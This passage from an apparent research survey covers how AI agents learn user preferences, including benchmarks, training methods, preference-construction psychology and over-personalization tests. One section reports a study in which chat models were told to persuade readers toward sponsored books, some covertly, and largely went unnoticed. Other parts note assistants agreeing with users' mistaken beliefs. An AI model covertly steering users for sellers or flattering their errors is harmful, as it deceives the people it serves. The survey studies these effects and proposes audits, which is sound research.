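| Unavailable, so the agent must find a substitute | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Noticed only when the agent shows relevant facts | 0.17 | 0.52 |

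The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because agents get some credit even for the ones they miss. In the travel tasks, a missed flexible preference still earns between 0.3 and 0.7. If missed preferences earn 0.5 on average, a score of 0.85 means agents met only about 70% of flexible preferences, compared with 76% of stable ones.

Some of the success with stable preferences is also luck. Many products are dairy-free, for example, so a model can meet that preference without knowing about it. In at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 bought something without messaging the user after the initial request, yet it scored 0.71 on preferences the user had not stated.

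When something is unavailable, the agent has to learn what the user wants, find that nobody sells it, and ask what they would accept instead. The last kind of preference is harder to ask about, because the user can't name it yet. *ACCORD* calls it the hardest kind in both domains, but in the travel tasks three of the five models did slightly worse when the user wanted something unavailable. The travel database has only about 14 options for each part of a trip, so an agent that describes a few of them has a fair chance of mentioning the relevant fact.

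Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, met every preference in 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. Requiring models to state before each step whether they were still unsure about the user's preferences made little difference to the stronger models, but it led Llama 3.1 70B to ask so many questions that it completed only 23% of the travel tasks, down from 96%.

### Gradual delivery and indirect wording

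UserBench's users reveal preferences one at a time and word them indirectly, so we can't tell from its scores which causes more trouble. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested gradual delivery without the indirect wording. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving math problems, and split each into short pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

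The researchers compared three ways of giving a model the same information:

- The original instruction in one message.
- All the pieces as a list in one message.
- One piece per turn, with a simulated user choosing which to reveal next.

Averaged over 15 models, presenting the pieces of the instruction together in a list kept 95% of the original score, while presenting them over several turns lowered the score by 39%. Splitting and rewording the instruction therefore did little harm by itself. Indirect wording can't explain the drop either, because the user states every fact plainly.

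Laban and Hayashi found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers. A model might assume that Jay needs 100 snowballs and keep working from that figure after learning the real one. Models' scores in the best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, spreading the information over just two messages was enough to cause the problem. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it reached with the original instruction.

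Newer models have improved only somewhat. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison and found a loss of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on four of the tasks. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 55%. The drop was small for some models on code, where GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93%, but large on database queries. Five of the eight models, which differ widely in size, scored 42% or 43% on the split queries, so part of the loss may come from the test items. For example, some pieces may become ambiguous when they arrive separately.

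Chen and colleagues also had users consider a change and reject it. A customer who is buying four bags might ask about buying two, then decide to stay with four. Accuracy fell from 55% to 47%, although the task was unchanged. With two neutral clarifications instead of the rejected change, accuracy was 51%, so about half of the loss came from the extra conversation alone. Many of the new errors involved the rejected content. An assistant might, for example, book a beach hotel because the user briefly wondered about one. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative losses of up to about 30% when users do change their request partway through.

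If a model's earlier replies mislead it, one remedy is to remove them. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) has a second model reconstruct the request from the user's messages alone and, if it finds problems, restart the conversation from the reconstructed request. On coding tasks selected for their difficulty, this raised the success rate from 16% to 64%. Deleting all the assistant's messages also works well when instructions are split across messages. In a test of customer-service agents, however, it reduced success to zero because the deleted messages contained the results of earlier actions. Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and found that this fixed 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures.

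Deleting the assistant's replies would be especially risky when users reveal preferences by choosing, because "I'll take the second one" can't be understood without the list of options. In PrefEval's gluten example, the assistant's description of the salad bar was also the best clue to why the user had picked it.

Revealing information bit by bit can also affect what a system looks up. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Handa and Azad split questions across several messages and had ten models answer them from a collection of documents. Answer quality fell by 12% on average when the search used all of the user's messages so far, and by 16% when it used only the latest. An agent that searches for hotels using only the user's last message could likewise miss earlier requirements.

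The split-instruction experiments show that models do worse when instructions arrive gradually, even when every statement is plain. PrefEval's results with a reminder show that models also do worse when preferences are worded indirectly, even when the number of unrelated turns stays the same. The two losses come from different tasks and models, so we can't compare their sizes. A fairer comparison would give the same agent UserBench's preferences as plain statements and as hints, with each version delivered both all at once and one preference per turn.

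### Training agents to find out what users want

Models that already do well with complete instructions may be able to learn from their own answers to those instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models this way and largely closes the performance gap between split and complete instructions. Chen and colleagues used a similar method for conversations with proposed changes and raised the average accuracy of four models by 11 points. In both cases, the user eventually supplies everything the model needs, whereas an agent in UserBench must also learn to ask questions.

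Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask questions, but it is hard to tell which questions helped, because an agent may find out exactly what the user wants and then book the wrong flight. GRPO, the method used to train PersonaMem-v2's models, learns nothing from a group of attempts at the same task if they all earn the same reward. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InfoPO* that early in training this happened in 38% of groups on a set of eight interactive tasks, and in 76% on a harder customer service test.

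InfoPO therefore also rewards each turn for how much the reply changes what the agent does next:

*r* = average over the next action's tokens of [log P(token | history, reply) − log P(token | history, no reply)]

For the second term, the method replaces the reply with "No information found" and calculates how likely the agent would then be to take the same action. Suppose the agent asks about layovers, hears that the user is always in a hurry, and searches for direct flights. If each token of that search had a probability of 0.6 with the reply and 0.2 without it, the reward would be the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If the user had no preference and the probabilities were the same, the reward would be zero.

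Unlike expected information gain, this reward is small when an answer reveals a preference but doesn't change what the agent does. It measures only the effect on the next action, though, so it may undervalue an answer that becomes useful five turns later. It also doesn't distinguish a correct change of plan from a mistaken one. InfoPO relies on the ordinary reward for completing the task to make that distinction, and it gives the information reward less weight when the attempts differ in success.

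On a travel task from the same environment as UserBench, training with InfoPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.28 to 0.59. The best of the other reinforcement learning methods reached 0.54, so most of the gain came from training in general. Trained with only the information reward, the model scored 0.35. These scores aren't comparable with those in the UserBench table, since GPT-4o mini scores 0.60 here and at most 0.28 there.

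A reward for informative replies might encourage an agent to ask vague questions that produce long answers. Kong and colleagues checked the 10% of turns with the highest information reward and found that 59% were specific clarifications and 12% were broad, open questions.

In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on preferences about the conversation itself. One simulated user is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She says she feels worn out, and her hidden preference is for someone to listen without giving advice. Her answers get shorter if the assistant offers a plan for becoming more productive, but she opens up if it acknowledges how hard she has been trying. The assistant sees a description of her personality but not her preference, which it has eight rounds to infer from her reactions.

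The training set has 128 such characters with 32 hidden preferences, each shared by four characters. GRPO normally calculates an attempt's advantage by dividing the difference between its reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With few attempts, this can exaggerate trivial differences. If four attempts earn 0.50 and a fifth earns 0.51, the fifth has an advantage of 2 and is strongly reinforced. PB-GRPO still compares each attempt with the average for the same character, but divides by the standard deviation across all characters with the same preference. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the fifth attempt's advantage falls to 0.08.

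With 100 new characters, the trained model succeeded in 64% of conversations, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO and 39% for a method that measures the spread across all characters together.

### How realistic are simulated users?

All of these agents were trained or tested with simulated users who never lose patience. UserBench doesn't penalize extra questions, and its users answer later questions as readily as early ones. They also describe their own preferences accurately, which real people can't always do. The simulated user in *Found in Conversation* never changes goals, takes anything back or brings up an unrelated subject. Laban and Hayashi think such orderly conversations make models look more reliable than they would be with real people.

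Some features of simulated users make the task harder than it would be with real people. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticizes the users in the split-instruction tests for not correcting a model's wrong assumptions. A real person who needed 60 snowballs would probably object to a plan for 100. UserBench's users refuse to answer broad questions, but many travellers would answer "Any preferences for the hotel?" with a useful list. An agent trained on these users could learn to ask ten narrow questions when one broad question would be enough.

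Simulated users also sometimes fail to reveal preferences at the right time. *ACCORD* tested its simulated user, played by GPT-5.1, and found that when the agent mentioned a fact that should have prompted a new preference, the user revealed the preference only 78% of the time in the shopping tasks and 75% in the travel tasks. Some of the low scores for late preferences are therefore due to the simulator's errors. The user also sometimes made the tasks too easy by revealing an acceptable substitute before the agent had said that the original choice was unavailable. This happened in 16% of the replies that revealed a substitute in shopping and 13% in travel.

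Testing an agent with a different simulator can show whether it has only adapted to the one it was trained with. Kong and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-4o mini as the user and tested it with GPT-4.1, and the average score on the eight interactive tasks hardly changed (0.55 and 0.56). But both simulated users are language models with similar instructions, so an agent that does equally well with both could still annoy people.

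In PB-GRPO, Claude Sonnet 4 both simulates the users and grades the conversations, using the same written description of what each user wants. An assistant could learn to produce sympathy that Claude rates highly, whether or not a worn-out student would find it comforting. Wang and colleagues have not yet compared the grades with human judgements.

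## What if the user has not yet formed a preference?

The shopper in *ACCORD* realized they wanted a pack of 19 servings only when the agent mentioned that size. Many real users know even less at the start. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, although it affects which ground they can safely walk on. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses this example to argue that an assistant can't rely on questions alone. The user can't say what lug depth they prefer until someone has explained what it is.

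The Bayesian methods in earlier sections assume that the user's preference θ exists before the assistant asks about it, and they treat each answer as evidence of θ. If the user forms the preference while answering, the question helps create the preference it was meant to measure.

### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists came to this idea through experiments in which people contradicted themselves. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, describes one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

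- The *safe bet* had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The *long shot* had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Participants first chose whether they would rather play a safe bet or a long shot, each worth nine chips on average. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot. An assistant would have concluded that these people preferred the safe bet if it had asked them to pick, but the long shot if it had asked for prices.

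This is called a *preference reversal*, and it can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but values the safe bet at $2 and the long shot at $4. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for $4, let them swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $2. They lose $2 without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the process.

Slovic attributes most reversals to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people who set one start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. With non-cash prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled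 in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when a choice comes up rather than recall one, and that the way they are asked affects the result. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) explain that people can process only so much information, so they often have no well-defined preference in advance and use whatever strategy suits the task. A shopper in a hurry, for example, might compare only prices. In his 1991 article *Value Elicitation*, Baruch Fischhoff warns that researchers who assume people have ready-made values may read too much into an answer, while those who assume they don't may read too little.

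### The case for hidden preferences

The opposing view is that people do have stable preferences but find them hard to report. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context often matters, but argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed shows only how hard it is to judge absolute values and trade-offs. A shopper, for example, may not know whether a pillow labelled "medium" will suit them, yet have a firm opinion after sleeping on it. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on the article, summarizes the further criticism that researchers exaggerated the role of construction by choosing the methods most likely to produce it.

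People may have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. The economist Charles Plott named this the "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. Its best support comes from market experiments. In 1979, Plott and David Grether tried to discredit preference reversals, but still found them after controlling for 13 possible flaws. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. These results don't settle the matter, because harsh penalties could also teach people to give consistent answers whether or not they had a preference to discover.

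In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) studied people instructing an AI. Participants conveyed their preferences better through choices than through written prompts, and as few as two choices predicted their decisions as well as a prompt did. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into a prompt, which suggests that the preferences already existed. But choices would also predict later choices under the constructive view, because people asked in the same way tend to use the same strategy. In Las Vegas, too, one choice between bets would probably have predicted the next choice better than a price would.

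*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that preferences can be both constructed and stable, since people can construct the same preference every time. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, suggest that people can do this because they work out specific preferences from more basic values, as they can't know what they want in every possible situation. A new hiker already prefers not to slip, so they will prefer deep lugs once they learn that these grip mud. A preference for one style of collar over another may have no such basis.

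### How CoPref models a user who is still learning

Saracay and colleagues turn this idea into a simulated user called CoPref. The user is looking for a particular item, the target, and the preferred value of each feature is whatever value the target has. If the target is a jumper that costs $15, the user wants something cheap. But at the start the user has a view on only a few features. Let *S*ₜ be the set of features on which the user has a view at turn *t*. Each message from the agent can enlarge it:

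*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {features that the message raises in a way that suits them}

What suits a feature depends on its type. The three types come from information economics, which classifies the qualities of products by what a buyer needs in order to judge them:

| Type of feature | What the user needs | What unlocks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Only to be asked | A question, examples or an explanation | Price |
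| Experience | To see some options | Examples | Whether a top has sequins |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

To check that real people behave like this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, participants could answer a question, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. None got through all ten without asking for help, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with, and gender was the only feature everybody treated the same way.

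The study shows that people want help, but it provides weaker evidence that the help created a preference. Someone who has always liked boat necks might ask for examples because they don't know the term. The researchers also gave participants only the kind of help they had asked for, so we don't know whether an explanation would have worked just as well for those who wanted examples. The participants were mostly young and were recruited by word of mouth.

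### CoShop

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to CoPref users. Each domain has 100 users, each based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the user for up to five turns and show up to ten items. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and writes a report recommending five items. The user, played by gpt-oss-120b, picks one of the five using only the preferences formed so far.

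The main score, *team accuracy*, is the share of users who pick their target. For that to happen, the agent must find the target and the user must recognize it. If the agent finds the right boots but never mentions width, the user may not be able to tell them from four similar pairs.

| Model | Clothes: preferences formed | Clothes: target in the report | Clothes: team accuracy | Films: team accuracy | Books: team accuracy |
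|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 65% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% | 49% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 45% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 44% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 32% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on average over the three domains when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% with CoPref users. Users' uncertainty explains only part of that drop, because the agent also has to collect preferences over a conversation, which is hard even when users know what they want. A second comparison isolates the effect of that uncertainty. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when users revealed their preferences gradually but a question was enough to unlock any feature, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

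GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest average team accuracy, 36%. It used all five turns and showed the most examples, so its users formed the most preferences. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and focused on searching the catalogue instead. A fifth of its questions were to confirm something users had already said clearly.

All the models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features, even though their instructions summarized the theory. The instructions also reminded them that users have limited attention, which may have made explaining fabrics seem like a waste of the user's time. The simulated users didn't prompt explanations either, because their messages reflect only the preferences they have already formed. A real shopper might ask what lyocell is.

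The missing explanations account for only part of the shortfall, however, and better examples could have made up most of it. About a quarter of the relevant features in the clothing tests were credence features, so an agent that never explained anything could still have helped users form about 75% of their preferences. The best model reached 54%. For films and books, the limits were about 90% and 85%, and the best results were 40% and 38%.

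The models showed items but mostly described features the user already knew about. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new. Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions with automatic ones listing every feature in the catalogue. The share of preferences formed with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 44% to 61%, and its team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. In the clothing tests, the share reached 73%, almost the maximum without explanations. But these descriptions covered 77 to 102 features, and few real shoppers would read one to the end.

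CoPref users are unusually good learners who form a preference after a single mention and never forget it or change their minds. But errors in detecting features may make the test harder than it should be. A language model reads each of the agent's messages to decide which features the agent raised, and it was right about only 74% of questions and 94% of items, so an agent can ask a good question and get no credit. The researchers tried making agents name the features in a fixed format instead, but performance fell sharply because the agents invented feature names.

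The way features are sorted is also questionable. A feature counts as a search feature if it appears in the customer's past purchases more often than the catalogue would predict, and as a credence feature if it is rare in the catalogue or the customer tends to avoid it. As a result, the name of a book's author is a credence feature for every user, even though readers don't need a technical explanation to have a favourite author. In the human study, by contrast, people disagreed about almost every feature.

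Despite its name, CoPref is closer to the view that preferences are hidden than to the view that people construct them. The target fixes every preference in advance, and the conversation only determines which ones the user becomes aware of. An agent can leave the user ignorant or describe an item wrongly, but it can't change which neckline they like. CoShop needs this fixed target to score the agents, so it can't detect an agent that changes what users want.

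### When the assistant changes what people want

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* uses its title to describe shopping assistants that help buyers choose while influencing them for sellers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chat with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's merit for the reader.

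The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
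| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the five groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it.

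The researchers infer that the models produced genuine conviction. Another possibility is that the chat tool found five books to match each request and the sponsored one was often about as suitable as the rest, in which case the steering did readers little harm. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a satisfaction measure can miss steering altogether, since persuasion more than doubled the share of sponsored choices without affecting how many people stood by them.

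An assistant that learns from choices should therefore account for its own influence. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a user is a thriller fan. Given a neutral description, 60% of fans and 20% of other readers would pick the thriller. After an enthusiastic pitch, those figures rise to 80% and 60%. If the user picks the thriller after the pitch, the probability that they are a fan is 57%, but an assistant that ignores the effect of its pitch would estimate 75%. After a second pick following another such pitch, the correct probability is 64%, but the assistant's estimate would be 90%. That overestimate would give it reason to recommend more thrillers.

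Assistants can also shift people's preferences without being told to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking with the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had wanted a person. Yet participants rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had originally chosen the AI. Those who had wanted a person may still have found the AI better than they expected, which would be a good reason to reconsider.

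In another study, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk with an AI every day for 28 days. The participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. A company that trained its assistant on what users say they prefer could count this change as a success, even though the assistant had helped cause it.

Simple questions may be less of a risk. Those in the GATE study produced no detectable shift in people's judgements, but GPT-4 had nothing to promote in that study.

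This is also a problem for *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Saracay and colleagues point out the connection and hope that an agent that teaches its users will make them better supervisors. In their tests, users who fully knew their preferences and had complete descriptions picked the target more often than the agent ranked it first. But those descriptions came from the catalogue. If a user learns everything they know about boots from the agent that recommends the boots, their approval isn't an independent check on the recommendation.

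### Informing and steering

An assistant can't avoid the problem by having no influence, because an explanation of lug depth is meant to change what the user asks for. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging influence, treats influence as acceptable unless a specific property makes it wrongful. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) likewise separates permissible changes in preference from manipulation.

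One proposal is to ask users how they want their preferences to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls these wishes *preference-change preferences*. People generally welcome changes that they bring about themselves by gaining knowledge or experience. A change is manipulation if someone else causes it deliberately and without the person's permission, even if the person knows about it. This matters for the e-book results, where warnings and labels made no significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. Someone who saw the label and chose the book anyway had not necessarily agreed to the sales pitch.

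Researchers can also measure influence against a baseline, which is how a person's preferences would have developed anyway. Nobody can observe this for an individual, but an experiment can estimate it for a group. In the e-book study, the chat with neutral descriptions is a reasonable baseline, which puts the effect of persuasion at about 34 percentage points. The size of the effect doesn't show whether the influence was wrong, though, because a good explanation of lug depth might change the choices of just as many first-time hikers.

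The conversation can provide better evidence. When told to persuade, the models in Salvi and colleagues' study wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about others, and were much more likely to attach warnings to the others. With neutral instructions, the descriptions hardly differed. The warnings, along with flat descriptions of the alternatives, predicted participants' choices better than any form of praise. An honest assistant may also have more to say about a better product, so a difference in one conversation proves little. But an auditor could randomly change which product earns the seller a commission and check whether the assistant's warnings change as a result.

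Such an audit would detect a commercial motive, but an assistant without one still has to decide what to mention and in what order. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic faced the same difficulty with surveys that ask how much people would pay to protect nature. They argued that survey designers should work like architects building a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. Designers would take people through each aspect of the decision systematically, so that others could inspect how each person reached an answer.

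A preference can be checked against the facts only if it rests on a factual claim. If a hiker wants boots with deep lugs because the assistant said they grip mud, someone can check whether they do. But if a shopper has come to like boat necks after seeing six flattering photographs of them and one dull picture of a crew neck, there is no such claim to check. The assistant could instead show both styles again later, equally well photographed, and see whether the shopper makes the same choice.

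## When should an inferred preference be left unused?

A user who likes short answers may still need a long one when asking whether two medicines are safe to take together. An assistant that leaves out the warnings to keep its answer short is *over-personalizing*, which means applying a remembered or inferred preference where it does not belong.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of over-personalisation. An assistant may bring in a preference irrelevant to the question, agree with a user's mistaken belief, or give nearly the same answer to different questions because one preference shapes them all. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether an assistant mentions private information in the wrong setting.

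### Why tests of preference following miss it

In PrefEval, the preference should shape the answer to every query, so a model that forced every stored preference into every reply could get full marks. RPEval, the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, adds queries where the preference is irrelevant. The assistant should ignore the preference in 691 of the 953 pairs in its hand-checked test set. The preference should determine the answer in only 133, so a model that treated every preference as decisive would score 14%.

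Tests of recall also fail to detect over-personalization. Hu, Long and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with several memory systems. On LoCoMo, a recall test, the model got 78% of the answers right with a system called MEMOS and 49% with plain retrieval. On OP-Bench, where a higher score means less over-personalization, it scored 42 with MEMOS, 56 with plain retrieval and 83 without memory. Across all the models and memory systems tested, adding memory lowered the OP-Bench score by 26% to 61%. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 13 models, with excessive agreement increasing even more than irrelevant personalization.

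OP-Bench has the opposite weakness when used alone, because an assistant that never uses its memory scores highest. A fair test needs both queries where the assistant should use its memory and queries where it shouldn't. Each kind should be scored separately, because a single average depends on how many of each the designers included.

### What RPEval found

RPEval gives each preference-query pair one of three labels. *Dominate* means the answer must respect the preference, as when a vegetarian orders food. *Support* means the preference can help but general suggestions are fine too, as when someone who likes spicy food asks about restaurants. *Ignore* means the preference should play no part, as when a fan of horror films plans a family trip.

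GPT-4.1 wrote everyday queries, then invented preferences to fit each label. Two people labelled about 1,000 pairs without seeing the model's labels. If either disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and could change their mind. The researchers dropped the roughly 4% of pairs on which someone still disagreed. Reading the reasons may have persuaded some annotators, so the remaining labels may look more clear-cut than they are.

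For the implicit version, a language model rewrote each preference as a conversation that implies it with the same strength and scope (see the first section). Strength and scope both affect the label. For example, a mild liking for spicy food can give way to a guest's tastes, but an allergy can't.

The researchers grouped the errors in written answers into five types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
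| Filter bubble | A parent who likes high-protein food asks for vegetable dishes for a child, and every suggestion contains added protein |
| Redundant information | A user who likes elegant tableware asks what to pack for camping with a dog, and the list includes a vase |
| Under-personalization | A user who dislikes films over two hours gets three longer ones |
| Low feasibility | A user who likes challenging routes asks for a family drive, and the answer includes an unrestored stretch of the Great Wall |
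| Verbose generation | A parent asks for calming crafts for a child, and the answer keeps mentioning the parent's competitive gaming |

In one part of the test, models only had to choose the right label. The table shows their accuracy when the prompt asked them to consider whether the preference was useful at all:

| Model | Explicit: "Ignore" pairs | Explicit: all pairs | Implicit: "Ignore" pairs | Implicit: all pairs |
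|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 38% | 16% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 66% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 53% | 24% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 51% | 12% | 49% |

People got 86% of the explicit "Ignore" pairs right and 95% of all explicit pairs. Whether a preference was explicit or implicit made little difference to the models here. It mattered more with a more basic prompt, when average accuracy was 49% for explicit preferences and 43% for implicit ones.

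The models did no better at leaving preferences out when they wrote answers. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 handled at most 8% of the "Ignore" cases correctly with either prompt, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B managed 38% to 46%. The paper concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The written answers support this, but Qwen did worst of the four in the labelling test. The basic prompt told models that they "need to refer to the user's persona", which is close to an instruction to over-personalize, but adding that some preferences might be inappropriate hardly helped.

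The researchers' method, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user worded the request. Suppose a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. If they had wanted their usual music, they would probably have asked differently. A language model ranks the three labels by how well each explains the wording, and ranks them again by how plausible each is for this user. The method then picks the label with the best combined rank. With RP-Reasoner, GPT-5's labelling accuracy rose from 52% to 76% for explicit preferences and from 46% to 77% for implicit ones.

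### Why models write what they would have rejected

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, compared what models decide about a preference with what they do when writing. The researchers used both versions of RPEval and BenchPreS, which tests whether a model respects the norms of different kinds of communication. In one condition, models labelled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". In another, a prompt asked them to consider which preferences were relevant and write an answer. GPT-5.4 then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for leakage, the researchers' term for how much an answer reflects preferences that it should have left out.

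In further conditions, models wrote down their decisions before answering, either in the same reply or in a separate call whose results they then received. These are averages over four models from the Ministral, Qwen and Gemma families:

| Test | Unsuitable preferences correctly labelled | Leakage: answer only | Leakage: decide and answer in one reply | Leakage: decide in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
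| BenchPreS | 88% | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| RPEval, explicit | 78% | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| RPEval, implicit | 71% | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The gap was largest for Gemma 4 31B on BenchPreS. The model correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences, but its answers had a leakage score of 9.4.

Deciding whether to use a preference before answering reduced leakage on all three tests. Making that decision in a separate call helped most on BenchPreS, but for implicit preferences it was no better than deciding and answering in a single reply. On average, models also used suitable preferences slightly more after a separate decision than when they only wrote an answer, so the method didn't simply make them more cautious.

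Implicit preferences made the decisions harder but didn't widen the gap. They leaked into ordinary answers less often than explicit preferences did, probably because the models used implicit preferences less overall, even when they were suitable. This may also be why a separate decision helped less, since more of the decisions were wrong to begin with.

Asking for a decision and an answer together made the decisions themselves worse. Ministral 3 8B correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to answer. To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two labels at the moment of decision, before the model had written any of the answer:

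*s* = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

When the prompt also asked for a personalized answer, *s* rose for every model on every test. When it asked for the fixed sentence "Task completed." instead, *s* barely changed or fell, so having a second task doesn't by itself explain the rise. For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, *s* rose by about 2.4, which would raise a 27% chance of choosing "Apply" to 81%.

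The models could still distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before, but they had become more likely to output "Apply" for both. Subtracting the average shift from *s* raised Ministral 3 8B's rate of correct rejections on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%. On explicit RPEval items, however, the model's leakage fell only from 5.4 to 4.9, so the shift doesn't account for all the over-personalization. Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS was between 8.0 and 8.2 at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

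Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar gap in eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. When it was uncertain whether an earlier preference still held, the models picked a suitable reply from a list 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. Two of the four listed replies were suitable, so guessing would give 50%. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they recognized a suitable reply about 65% of the time, still more than the 37% for writing one. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, they carried it out 95% of the time, so the difficulty again lay in choosing what to do.

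### When hints about identity change the answer

Sometimes the assistant guesses who the user is and acts on a preference the user never expressed. PersonaMem-v2 showed that models do better on preferences that fit a stereotype. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) directly tested whether hints of race, gender or age change the answers.

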